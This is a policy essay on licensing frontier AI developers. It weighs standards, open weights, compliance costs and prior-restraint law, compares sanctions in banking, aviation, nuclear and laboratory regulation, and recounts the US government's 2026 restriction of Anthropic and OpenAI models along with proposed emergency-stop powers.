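Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of rules that could apply to large companies, from disclosure to nuclear-style operating licences, without saying that developers should need licences. If lawmakers did choose a licence, their argument would favour one for the company, like a bank charter, over separate approval of every model. A company licence alone would not give the regulator an obvious moment to say no. British nuclear regulators solve this problem by including hold points in the licence. That could work here if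 the hold points came before decisions likely to produce a large gain in ability, though somebody would still have to judge what counted as large.

### Judging what is safe enough

The lack of an agreed standard is the most serious objection to licensing. The FDA knows many of the ways a drug can hurt people. It looks for liver damage, for example, and has statistics on how often drugs cause it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI involves "deep ambiguity", meaning that nobody can list all the possible harms or put reliable probabilities on them. The risks can also spread from one system to another, and several companies may share responsibility for a single product. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that if lawmakers simply copied drug approval, it would fit frontier AI badly.

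In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues find little consensus even on which harms AI regulation should address. They also say that computer scientists propose measures that may be illegal, while lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible. A regulator in this position could approve a dangerous model because it passed the wrong tests, and the approval would reassure customers who might otherwise have been careful.

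One reply is that a licence need not depend on detailed tests. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad duties, such as keeping models secure, and having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how each developer meets them. The rules would become more specific as people learned what worked. This approach assumes that officials who could not write a good technical rule can still judge whether a company's own plan is adequate.

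That is plausible, because people can often spot a hole in a plan they could not have written. But broad duties cost more to enforce than specific ones, since each case needs a judgement and the company will usually know more than the regulator. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators have limited expertise and want governments to build it up urgently. Until that happens, their approach depends most heavily on expertise that governments are short of.

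Carpenter's theory of drug approval supports a more hopeful reply. A company that needs approval has a reason to run more tests, and to run them the way the regulator wants. It also has a reason to protect its reputation with the regulator, because it will need approval for its next product. Both incentives would apply to AI developers, which release several models a year. But these incentives produce useful evidence only if the tests measure something real, and the FDA's requirements improved alongside medical research over decades. Carpenter and Ezell therefore want governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before requiring approval for AI models.

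Bullock (2026), writing with Christoph Winter, reaches a similar position, called "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build their ability to act later. The risk is that governments never act, or act only after a disaster. A government could reduce that risk by passing a licensing law now that would take effect when a named official certified that adequate tests existed, with a final date so that the official could not delay indefinitely.

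### Open weights and foreign developers

A licence binds only companies that the government can reach. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues use both cases to show how quickly abilities spread, though they add that, according to later research, such imitations fall short of the models they copy.

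Foreign companies can also catch up. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that almost every other frontier company, including Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, copied the approach behind o1. DeepSeek published the weights of its version four months after o1 appeared. A strict American licence would not have applied to DeepSeek's training, and no regulator could have recalled the downloaded copies.

A government can still require foreign companies to get a licence before selling in its market, as it does with medicines and aircraft. A licence requirement works for a paid service that hospitals and banks use openly. It does little about model weights that anyone can download free from a foreign website, because the people most likely to misuse them are unlikely to ask permission.

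Supporters can reply that a licence can be useful even if its effect is temporary. If other developers take six months to match the leader, a licence on the leader gives everyone six months to identify the new abilities and fix the weaknesses they exploit. This benefit depends on the law covering the leader. If licensing slowed American companies by more than their lead, the first developer to reach a dangerous ability would be outside the licensing system.

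Licensing could also require a separate decision, with a higher standard, for releasing weights, since a developer can withdraw a service but not a published file. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that governments could go much further once dangerous abilities had spread widely, because restrictions on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They would prefer heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models for defence.

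### A few companies and their regulator

The last claim, that the burden can fall on only a few companies, is the easiest to write into law. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan applied its main duties to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), that group would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A licence with the same threshold would exempt almost every start-up, but Jayapal's charter and ControlAI's compute licence would not.

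The threshold matters because the cost of compliance does not fall in proportion to a company's size. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earned $5 billion and all the revenue of one that earned $50 million. The smaller company might never grow large enough to compete. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the market, and suggest subsidies for smaller developers.

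In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that policies that keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies concentrate power and make society more fragile, because so many people then depend on the same systems. A hidden flaw in one company's model might affect much of the economy. They would rather make society resilient to misuse, for example through better computer security, than try to control who can build the technology.

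Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, even without a licensing requirement. Such a requirement could keep the number small permanently, including after training became cheaper. Raising the licensing threshold as the technology advanced would help by exempting older kinds of model. But it would also exempt models that remained dangerous after they became cheap to train, so lawmakers cannot fully protect both competition and safety.

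Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee. Officials who know less than a company tend to rely on what it tells them, and some will hope to work there. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making officials wait before joining a company they regulated, rotating staff between roles, and involving a wide range of groups in writing the rules.

The proposals also do not address a funding problem. ControlAI suggests funding its regulator with fees from the companies, and Jayapal's authority would rely on charter fees. If five companies each supplied an equal share of the money, revoking one licence would cut the regulator's income by a fifth. Congress could avoid this by guaranteeing the budget and treating the fees as a tax.

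### Slower innovation

Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, grants that recent models raise legitimate cybersecurity concerns but opposes government approval before release. The slowdown he warns of is real. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 40% during a two-month review. A developer that waited two months for each release would always be selling models well behind what it could build.

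Medicine provides some evidence of how much an approval requirement can reduce the number of new products. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman counted about 40 new drugs a year in the United States before Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, and about 16 a year afterwards. He attributed most of the fall to the law. Other economists replied that the decline had begun earlier and that fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too, so the law probably explains only part of it. Some of the lost drugs would also have been ineffective, and the law was meant to keep those off the market.

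Delaying a model's release for a licensing review can reduce safety as well as profits. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers, but it can also help the software's owners fix them first. A regulator could limit the harm from delay by letting selected defenders use the model during the review. Anderljung and colleagues also worry that badly designed rules would burden research on making AI reliable.

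The delay also depends on when the review starts. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main burden of drug approval comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. A careful AI developer would run many of the tests a regulator would require anyway. If the regulator agreed on the tests with the developer during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, it might need only a few more weeks at the end. That delay would be well worth it if the review prevented a catastrophe, but hard to justify if the review found nothing and the regulator had no good way to find problems.

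### Prior restraint of speech

American courts are especially hostile to laws that require official permission to speak, which they call prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to license films only with strict safeguards. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove that the film was not protected speech. A licensing system that made a developer prove its model safe and wait months for an answer would fail that test if the test applied.

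Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment doctrine on prior restraint applies to licensing frontier developers. The closest precedent concerns encryption software, which the government once required people to get a licence to publish abroad. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that this requirement was an unlawful prior restraint on source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

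Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can learn the programmer's ideas by reading billions of numbers. A licence condition about protecting weights from theft or isolating a test environment regulates conduct, while a condition about what a model may tell its users is much closer to censorship. Lawmakers who wanted a licence to survive a court challenge would base it on security, testing and control, and would not regulate ordinary opinions or political content.

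Licensing would still carry a political danger even if the courts approved it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that officials with power over releases would punish companies they disliked, and would be more tempted to do so when the product produces speech. It cites the administration's handling of releases in June, when nobody outside the talks knew what made a model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

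The same example supports a modest argument for licensing. The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI, but it calls the informal arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than a formal one. Under a statute, officials would have to give reasons, companies could appeal, and Congress could set limits. People who expect governments to intervene in an emergency whatever the law says therefore have a reason to prefer written rules.

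### Where companies and institutes stand in 2026

The companies have retreated from licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he would form a new agency to license powerful models and give it the power to revoke their licences. *Certified Safe* lists him and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, among the public supporters of approval before release. In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous" for America's lead. OpenAI's proposal to California after the summer's attacks would not require permission to train or release models.

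Anthropic's draft federal bill relies on reporting and is also very different from a licensing system. Both companies can reasonably say that they learned more about the difficulties of licensing after 2023, but they also became much larger and had more to lose from a regulator that could stop a release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes minimum standards and emergency powers that would work much like licence conditions, except that the government would have to justify stopping a company, rather than the company having to justify going ahead. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) would start with transparency instead. The two disagree mostly about whether government can already judge adequacy, and less about whether the risks are serious.

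Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, supports Jayapal's charter. According to Broadband Breakfast, she points out that the government already sets conditions for entering banking, medicines and nuclear power, and sees no reason to treat AI differently. The comparison is fair in principle, but regulators in those industries use agreed tests that an AI regulator would lack.

Voters seem more willing than legislators to accept strong rules. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported requiring a regulator to approve certain AI systems, and an April 2023 poll that put support at 70%. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by Hendrix, 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That survey measured dissatisfaction with the government's record, and people who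 want more regulation may still prefer fines or reporting duties to a licence.

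## Suspension and revocation: how the threat works and why it is seldom carried out

A regulator can punish a licensed company without revoking its licence. A fine costs the company money but leaves it free to carry on as before. A restriction narrows what the company may do, for example by forbidding a bank to open new branches. A suspension stops some or all of the licensed activity until the company meets stated conditions. In a non-renewal, the regulator lets the licence expire and refuses a new one, while revocation ends the licence early and permanently.

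Fines can also increase with the seriousness of the misconduct. The U.S. Code section *Violation of provisions of chapter* sets three levels of daily fine for national banks that break banking law. The basic maximum is $5,000 a day, rising to $25,000 for worse conduct, such as recklessness that forms part of a pattern. For knowing misconduct that causes a substantial loss, a bank can owe up to $1 million a day or 1% of its assets, whichever is less. Inflation adjustments have since raised these amounts.

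### The pyramid of sanctions

The standard account of how these penalties work together comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which argues for combining persuasion with punishment. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid, with advice and persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, fines and suspension, and revocation at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once it cooperates. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential recent model of how regulators enforce rules.

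In this model, mild measures such as warning letters work because companies know that severe ones could follow. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* argues that regulators can "speak softly when they carry big sticks", but adds that they also need a range of lesser sanctions. Suppose a regulator could only send warnings or revoke licences. If a company delivered an audit three months late, a warning would be too weak and revocation far too harsh, so the company could safely ignore the deadline. With intermediate sanctions, the regulator can respond proportionately to each refusal. If it eventually revokes the licence, it can show that milder measures failed.

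Braithwaite cites several studies as evidence for the approach. One, a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues of research on corporate crime, found that a mix of interventions was likely to deter companies best. That fits the pyramid, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from having a severe sanction at the top.

Regulators often keep to their mildest measures even when persuasion is failing. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of American banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. It found that regulators preferred to work informally with the banks, and that in about half the cases neither the capital nor the underlying problem improved. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, and GAO thought regulators could and should have been tougher in 37 cases. Because regulators chose which banks to treat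 harshly, the comparison can't establish that the harsher treatment caused the improvement. If they saved their strongest powers for the worst banks, though, the comparison would understate how well those powers worked.

### Why a company may not believe the threat

Revoking the licence of a company that millions of people rely on hurts those people as well as the company. The company knows this and may conclude that the regulator would never revoke it.

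Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $80 million, and the regulator is certain to notice if the company skips it. The table shows three sanctions the regulator might threaten, each considered separately.

| Sanction | Cost to the company | Chance that the regulator uses it | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | $50 million | 80% | $40 million |
| Limit on growth | $1 billion | 20% | $200 million |
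| Revocation | $20 billion | 0.2% | $40 million |

A company that cared only about money would pay for the measure only if it faced the limit on growth. Revocation would cost it 20 times as much but is 100 times less likely, so it deters no better than the fine. To make revocation work, the regulator would have to convince the company that the chance of losing its licence was above 0.4%.

A threat to revoke a developer's licence is hard to make credible because the chance that the regulator will carry it out depends on the harm to everyone else. If revocation would prevent $5 billion of expected damage but cost the company's customers $30 billion, a sensible regulator would not revoke the licence. A limit on the company's growth that prevented $3 billion of damage and cost customers $1 billion would be worth using. Making the top sanction harsher does not help if it also makes the regulator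 more reluctant to use it.

A company can also protect itself from revocation by becoming harder to replace. The threat is therefore weakest against the largest companies, whose failures may do the most damage.

### HSBC and TD Bank

American banking law contains an explicit threat of this kind. If a national bank is convicted of money laundering, the Comptroller of the Currency must notify it of an intention to terminate its charter and must schedule a hearing. If the conviction is for certain related offences, such as wilfully breaking the rules on reporting suspicious money, the Comptroller can choose whether to take these steps.

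Neither conviction makes termination automatic. The U.S. Code tells the Comptroller to weigh five factors:

- how far directors and senior executives knew of the crime or took part in it;
- whether the bank already had policies designed to prevent it;
- whether the bank cooperated fully with investigators;
- what new controls it has introduced since;
- whether closing the bank would threaten the local community's access to deposits and credit.

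The last factor gives a bank that a community depends on a better case for keeping its charter, so the law itself makes the threat of revocation less credible for such a bank.

In December 2012 HSBC admitted that its American bank had failed to stop criminals laundering at least $881 million of drug money, and that the group had broken sanctions on Iran and other countries. It agreed to pay about $1.92 billion, roughly five weeks of its income. The Justice Department deferred prosecution for five years, so there was no conviction and no hearing about the American bank's charter.

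Internal Treasury emails in the House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) describe the events leading to HSBC's deferred prosecution agreement. The Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution. On a call in September 2012, the Comptroller's staff said that a guilty plea would require a decision on whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's charter. British regulators replied that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. In November, Attorney General Eric Holder offered HSBC the agreement.

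The report concludes that fear of the consequences drove Holder's decision. The committee's Republican staff wrote it, and the committee never adopted it. The emails support its conclusion, but only indirectly, because they came from Treasury officials and the Justice Department had not handed over its own records. Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, but two months later he told the House that no bank was too big to jail.

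The guilty plea under discussion concerned the reporting rules, for which a charter hearing is optional. Officials feared revocation, but the Comptroller could have declined to hold a hearing, or held one and left the charter in place. The officials' fear of revocation, the most severe sanction, made a lesser one, a criminal conviction, harder to use.

The case of another large bank, BNP Paribas, suggests that the authorities could have separated conviction from the loss of a licence. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to sanctions offences in 2014 and kept its licences. New York's banking regulator suspended the bank's right to process dollar payments for a year, but only for the business lines at the centre of the misconduct, and no financial crisis followed.

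A decade later, in October 2024, TD Bank became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. The Justice Department put the total penalties at about $3 billion. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the department (Warren, 2024), the bank did not monitor 92% of its transactions by volume between January 2018 and April 2024, and three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through it.

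Warren accused prosecutors of arranging the charges to avoid a charter hearing. The bank pleaded guilty only to conspiracy, while its holding company, which has no bank charter to lose, pleaded guilty to the reporting failures themselves. Prosecutors charged the bank under the general conspiracy law, which the charter provision does not list (Justice Department, 2024). A conviction under the money-laundering law's own conspiracy offence would apparently have required the notice.

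This fits Warren's account but does not prove the prosecutors' motive. The bank's conspiracy covered three kinds of offence, and the general law let prosecutors put all three in one charge. Even with a hearing, TD might well have kept its charter under the five factors.

### Limits on growth

TD did receive a severe sanction of another kind. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks at their level at the end of September 2024, about $434 billion (OCC 2024). The banks can keep serving customers, but they need the OCC's consent to open a branch, and their board must justify its spending on remedial work before paying a dividend.

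If the banks miss their deadlines, the OCC may make them shrink by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. Three full cuts would leave them about 20% smaller, but each is small enough that the regulator could plausibly impose it. Banking Dive points out that the cap does not cover TD's other businesses, such as its securities arm, which can still expand.

The Federal Reserve had used the same idea against Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 it capped the bank's assets at $1.95 trillion. To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to submit plans for better board oversight and risk management, carry them out and pass an outside review. The first review was originally due by September 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025.

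In the seven years from the end of 2017, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew by 58% while those of Wells Fargo hardly changed. That was a heavy cost, and Wells Fargo eventually met the conditions, but seven years is a long time to fix a bank's management. One case is not enough to show whether the bank's problems were unusually deep or the cap was too easy to live with.

The Federal Reserve could also adjust the cap. In April 2020 it loosened the cap so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic, but required the bank to give up its profits from them.

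Neither bank's cap had a fixed end date. Legal scholar David Zaring told American Banker (*TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*) that such a strong remedy would be better with an expiry date. He has a point, since an open-ended cap gives officials great power over a company, but a firm expiry date would let a bank wait out the cap. One compromise is for the cap to lapse unless the regulator explains in writing, perhaps once a year, which conditions the bank has not met.

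Aviation regulators have limited growth too. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for almost three weeks while airlines inspected them. It also capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Revoking the factory's production certificate would have hurt airlines badly, because Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, already had years of orders to fill.

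At first the limit had little effect on Boeing, which was already building fewer than 38 aircraft a month while it repaired its production methods. Boeing also lost almost two months to a strike in late 2024 and reached the limit only around May 2025. The FAA tracked six quality measures, including the amount of work done out of sequence, and agreed in October 2025 to let Boeing build 42 a month. The limit removed the incentive to speed up too soon, but the FAA had also sent more inspectors into the factory, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the limit.

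### Automatic closure of failing banks

All these sanctions depended on an official deciding to act. In 1991 GAO recommended a "tripwire" system for banks, in which specific unsafe practices would require prompt and forceful action. Congress created a version of it that year, based mainly on a bank's capital, meaning its own funds. As capital falls, regulators gain powers to stop the bank growing, replace its directors and block executives' bonuses. Once the bank is critically short of capital, which generally means 2% of its assets or less, the regulator has 90 days under the U.S. Code to appoint a receiver to take it over.

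Despite the limit, the regulator can choose another course if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees and the regulator records why it would work better. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator renews it. Suppose a bank became critically short on 1 January 2027. The first deadline would be 1 April, and two 90-day extensions would take it to 28 September. If the bank was still critically short on average from October to December, the regulator would have to appoint a receiver. It could avoid doing so only if the bank met several tests, such as having a positive net worth, and the heads of both agencies certified that they did not expect the bank to fail.

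The default still matters, because this rule requires the regulator to give a written reason for keeping the bank open, whereas under most licensing laws a company stays in business if the regulator does nothing.

The results were disappointing in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every failed bank that had gone through the process caused a loss to the fund, and these losses were about as large, relative to assets, as those at failed banks that had not. The comparison covers only failed banks, so it omits any that survived because the rule led them to raise capital in time. Regulators told GAO that the rule did encourage banks to raise capital and that it made closures more orderly.

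The rule's main weakness was its trigger, a fall in the bank's capital. Bad loans and poor management usually appear well before capital falls, and by the time it does, the bank may be past saving. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average, yet regulators often took no formal action or acted only in the last days. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, likewise found that regulators had applied the rule properly but that its reliance on capital limited it. Silicon Valley Bank was an extreme case of the same problem. It still counted as well capitalised until a depositor run destroyed it within two days in March 2023.

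Regulators can carry out this threat against ordinary banks because the public loses little. The FDIC usually arranges for another bank to take over the accounts, often over a weekend, and insured depositors keep their money. The owners lose their investment and the managers usually lose their jobs. A 2010 law also requires the largest banks to write plans for their own orderly failure, although nobody has yet tested one on a giant bank.

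### Shutdowns at a reactor and a laboratory

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to stop producing power, a week after receiving a report that operators were sleeping in the control room. Investigators found that operators had also played video games there, and that supervisors had tolerated this behaviour. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, had to submit a detailed plan for running the plant safely and get the NRC's approval before restarting.

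The company's first proposals focused on the operators. In early 1988 the nuclear industry's own institute told the company's board that the deeper problem was management, and the chairman and president left that year. The first reactor restarted in the spring of 1989, two years after the order. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, far less than the cost of two years of replacement power.

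The order was harsh, but households kept their electricity because other plants on the regional grid could supply it. If the region had had no spare capacity, the regulator would have found it much harder to wait two years for better management.

In the laboratory case, one part of the federal government shut down work by another. The Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, studies dangerous pathogens such as the Ebola virus. To handle pathogens on a federal list, it must by law register with a programme that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps to run, so its registration is in effect a licence.

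In May 2018 a flood damaged the steam plant that sterilised the institute's wastewater, and the institute switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors later found problems with that system and with how staff followed safety procedures. In July 2019 the CDC halted all work on the listed pathogens, although it knew of no escape and no illness among the staff. It let limited work resume in November and restored the full registration in March 2020.

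The halt interrupted research for eight months, but no patient or city relied on the laboratory from day to day. The partial restart also let the CDC watch the repaired system handle a small amount of work before allowing the rest.

### Notice, hearing and appeal

A company facing the loss of its licence may be innocent, so the law gives it a chance to answer. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, normally requires an agency to give the company written notice of the facts and an opportunity to comply before suspending or revoking its licence. The agency can skip this step if the violation was wilful or if public health or safety requires faster action.

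At a formal hearing, the agency generally has to prove its case on the balance of the evidence, whereas a company first applying for a licence has to prove that it deserves one. Refusing to renew a licence can put the burden back on the company. But if the company applies for renewal on time, its old licence for a continuing activity stays valid until the agency makes a final decision, so the expiry date alone will not stop an unsafe operator.

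A bank facing the loss of its charter after a conviction gets a hearing before the Comptroller decides, and then has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the decision. An appeal does not suspend the Comptroller's order unless the court says so. Under a separate provision, a bank can forfeit its charter if its directors knowingly break banking law or let their staff do so, but the Comptroller must first prove the violation in court.

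All this takes time, and a dangerous company can do harm in the meantime. The usual solution is to suspend the licence first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer's licence after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a full hearing because it had good grounds for suspicion, but that it had violated his rights by not guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterwards.

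Many companies never use these protections. TD accepted its growth limit through the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) without a contested hearing. A settlement is quicker for both sides, but it leaves outsiders little tested evidence of whether the sanction was fair. Settlements may also favour large companies, because a regulator that fears the consequences of revoking their licences has more reason to bargain.

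### What made a sanction usable

The table compares the cases by four features that might make a regulator more willing to act.

| Case | Automatic trigger | Limited to part of the business | Written conditions for release | Essential services continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSBC's charter, not revoked | No, a hearing was optional | No | No | Officials doubted it |
| Banks critically short of capital | Yes, with exceptions | No | Yes, before closure | Yes, usually under another bank |
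| Wells Fargo | No | Yes, growth only | Yes | Yes |
| TD Bank | No | Yes, mainly growth | Yes | Yes |
| Boeing | No | Yes, growth only | Partly, through six measures | Yes |
| Peach Bottom | No | No | Yes | Yes, from other plants |
| Fort Detrick | No | Yes, listed pathogens only | Yes | Little daily service at stake |

The need to keep essential services running looks like the most important factor. In every case where the authority acted, the public could manage without what it stopped. Automatic triggers were rare, and the one in the table often came too late. However, these are a few well-known cases, and a full count might change the ranking.

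For a licensed frontier developer, the closest equivalent to a growth limit would be a ban on training or releasing a more capable model while its existing models stayed available. Because AI improves so quickly, the harm to the developer would grow much faster than it did for Wells Fargo. Even a three-month limit would therefore be a serious penalty, and a regulator could lift it before it did lasting damage.

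The limit would need careful wording, because if it capped only training computation, the developer could get around it by training more efficiently. Even a well-worded limit would not address a danger in a model already on sale. The regulator would have to restrict the existing service, and customers would need an alternative. A licence could require the developer to keep an older, safer model ready to replace the current one, much as large banks have to plan for their own failure.

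An automatic trigger would be harder to design for AI developers than for banks, because AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio. The regulator could use easily verified events, such as a missed audit or an outside test in which the testers stole model weights. The first penalty should be a small restriction, because a regulator is likely to look for a way around any rule that forces it to shut down a major company over one late document.

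## Stopping a frontier developer: the events of 2026 and the powers proposed

In June 2026 the American government took two of the most capable AI models off the market and delayed a third, although no statute required their developers to hold a licence. Parts of the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, look like a response to those events.

### The order of 2 June

In May the White House drafted an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, reportedly for 90 days. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours before. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. Several technology executives had also objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back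 version of AI executive order* (2026).

Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. General release comes after that, so the public could wait well over a month. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the tests and the access scheme.

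Developers can decline to take part. The order's third section, which creates the scheme, states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or pre-clearance requirement. That limit applies only to the third section, so the Commerce Department kept the powers it already had under other laws, and it used them ten days later.

### The 18-day restriction on Anthropic

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department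 sent the letter.

The department used export controls, which can apply inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5, which it had released days earlier. The company called the response "disproportionate", according to Insurance Journal (2026), and warned that the same approach could halt new models generally. The warning has some merit, because testers routinely find jailbreaks in leading models, and few models would stay on sale if any jailbreak justified a withdrawal.

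Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology. But he objected that this concern was vague and came from a misunderstanding, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

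In its letter of 30 June, the Commerce Department cited promises by Anthropic to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department reserved the right to bring back licensing requirements if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed, a condition that could cover almost anything. The restriction on two models therefore ended with something close to licence conditions on all the company's later ones.

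### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported the request. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

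The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That was probably part of the reason, but OpenAI was already showing the government its models before launch and might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

The White House met AI companies to discuss how it would review their most advanced models, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for these reviews in early August, about when the 60 days ran out, and then declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what tests a model has to pass, or whether officials apply the same ones to every company.

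### Licensing without criteria or an appeal

The critics complain mainly that the administration used the powers of a licensing authority without the limits that a licensing law would impose. It decided who could use a new model and when the public could have it, but published no safety standard and no procedure for a company that disagreed. The Center for American Progress worries about abuse as well as error. It warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse the other, or delay a model to help a competitor. It does not claim that either has happened.

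Anthropic's other dispute with the government makes the worry more plausible. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a federal judge in California ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's insistence on safeguards against using its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But an appeals panel in Washington had earlier declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, as MeriTalk noted.

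The August ruling addressed the Pentagon's label, not the export controls. An administration can dislike a company and still have a genuine security concern about its product. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The administration argues that it responded to a particular weakness in models with unusual hacking ability and stopped once the weakness was under control. Anthropic added safeguards, and the Commerce Department reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands before lifting the controls. Officials can also point out that the June order rejects mandatory licensing and that OpenAI agreed to its delay. BGR, whose analysis quotes a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considers a voluntary framework a workable start.

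Secrecy is also partly defensible, because publishing a jailbreak would help people use it. That is a reason to keep the details from the public, but not from the company that had to fix the problem.

Anthropic also had little chance of a quick appeal. If the order rested on the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, the company could not have used the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court, because the statute exempts most decisions made under it. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional.

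The restriction showed that a government can get a leading model switched off within hours and its safeguards changed within weeks. It is harder to say whether this made anyone safer, because that depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and officials have not published their evidence.

### Four ways to order a stop

The table compares the emergency powers in three American proposals with the one that the European Union already has.

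| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Appeal | Maximum penalty for defiance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | Hearing within the department, then the federal district court in Washington | $10 million per violation per day; ten years in prison if wilful |
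| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident that has already happened outside structured testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | No stated limit | Petition to the Secretary, and review by the federal appeals court in Washington | $20 million a day |
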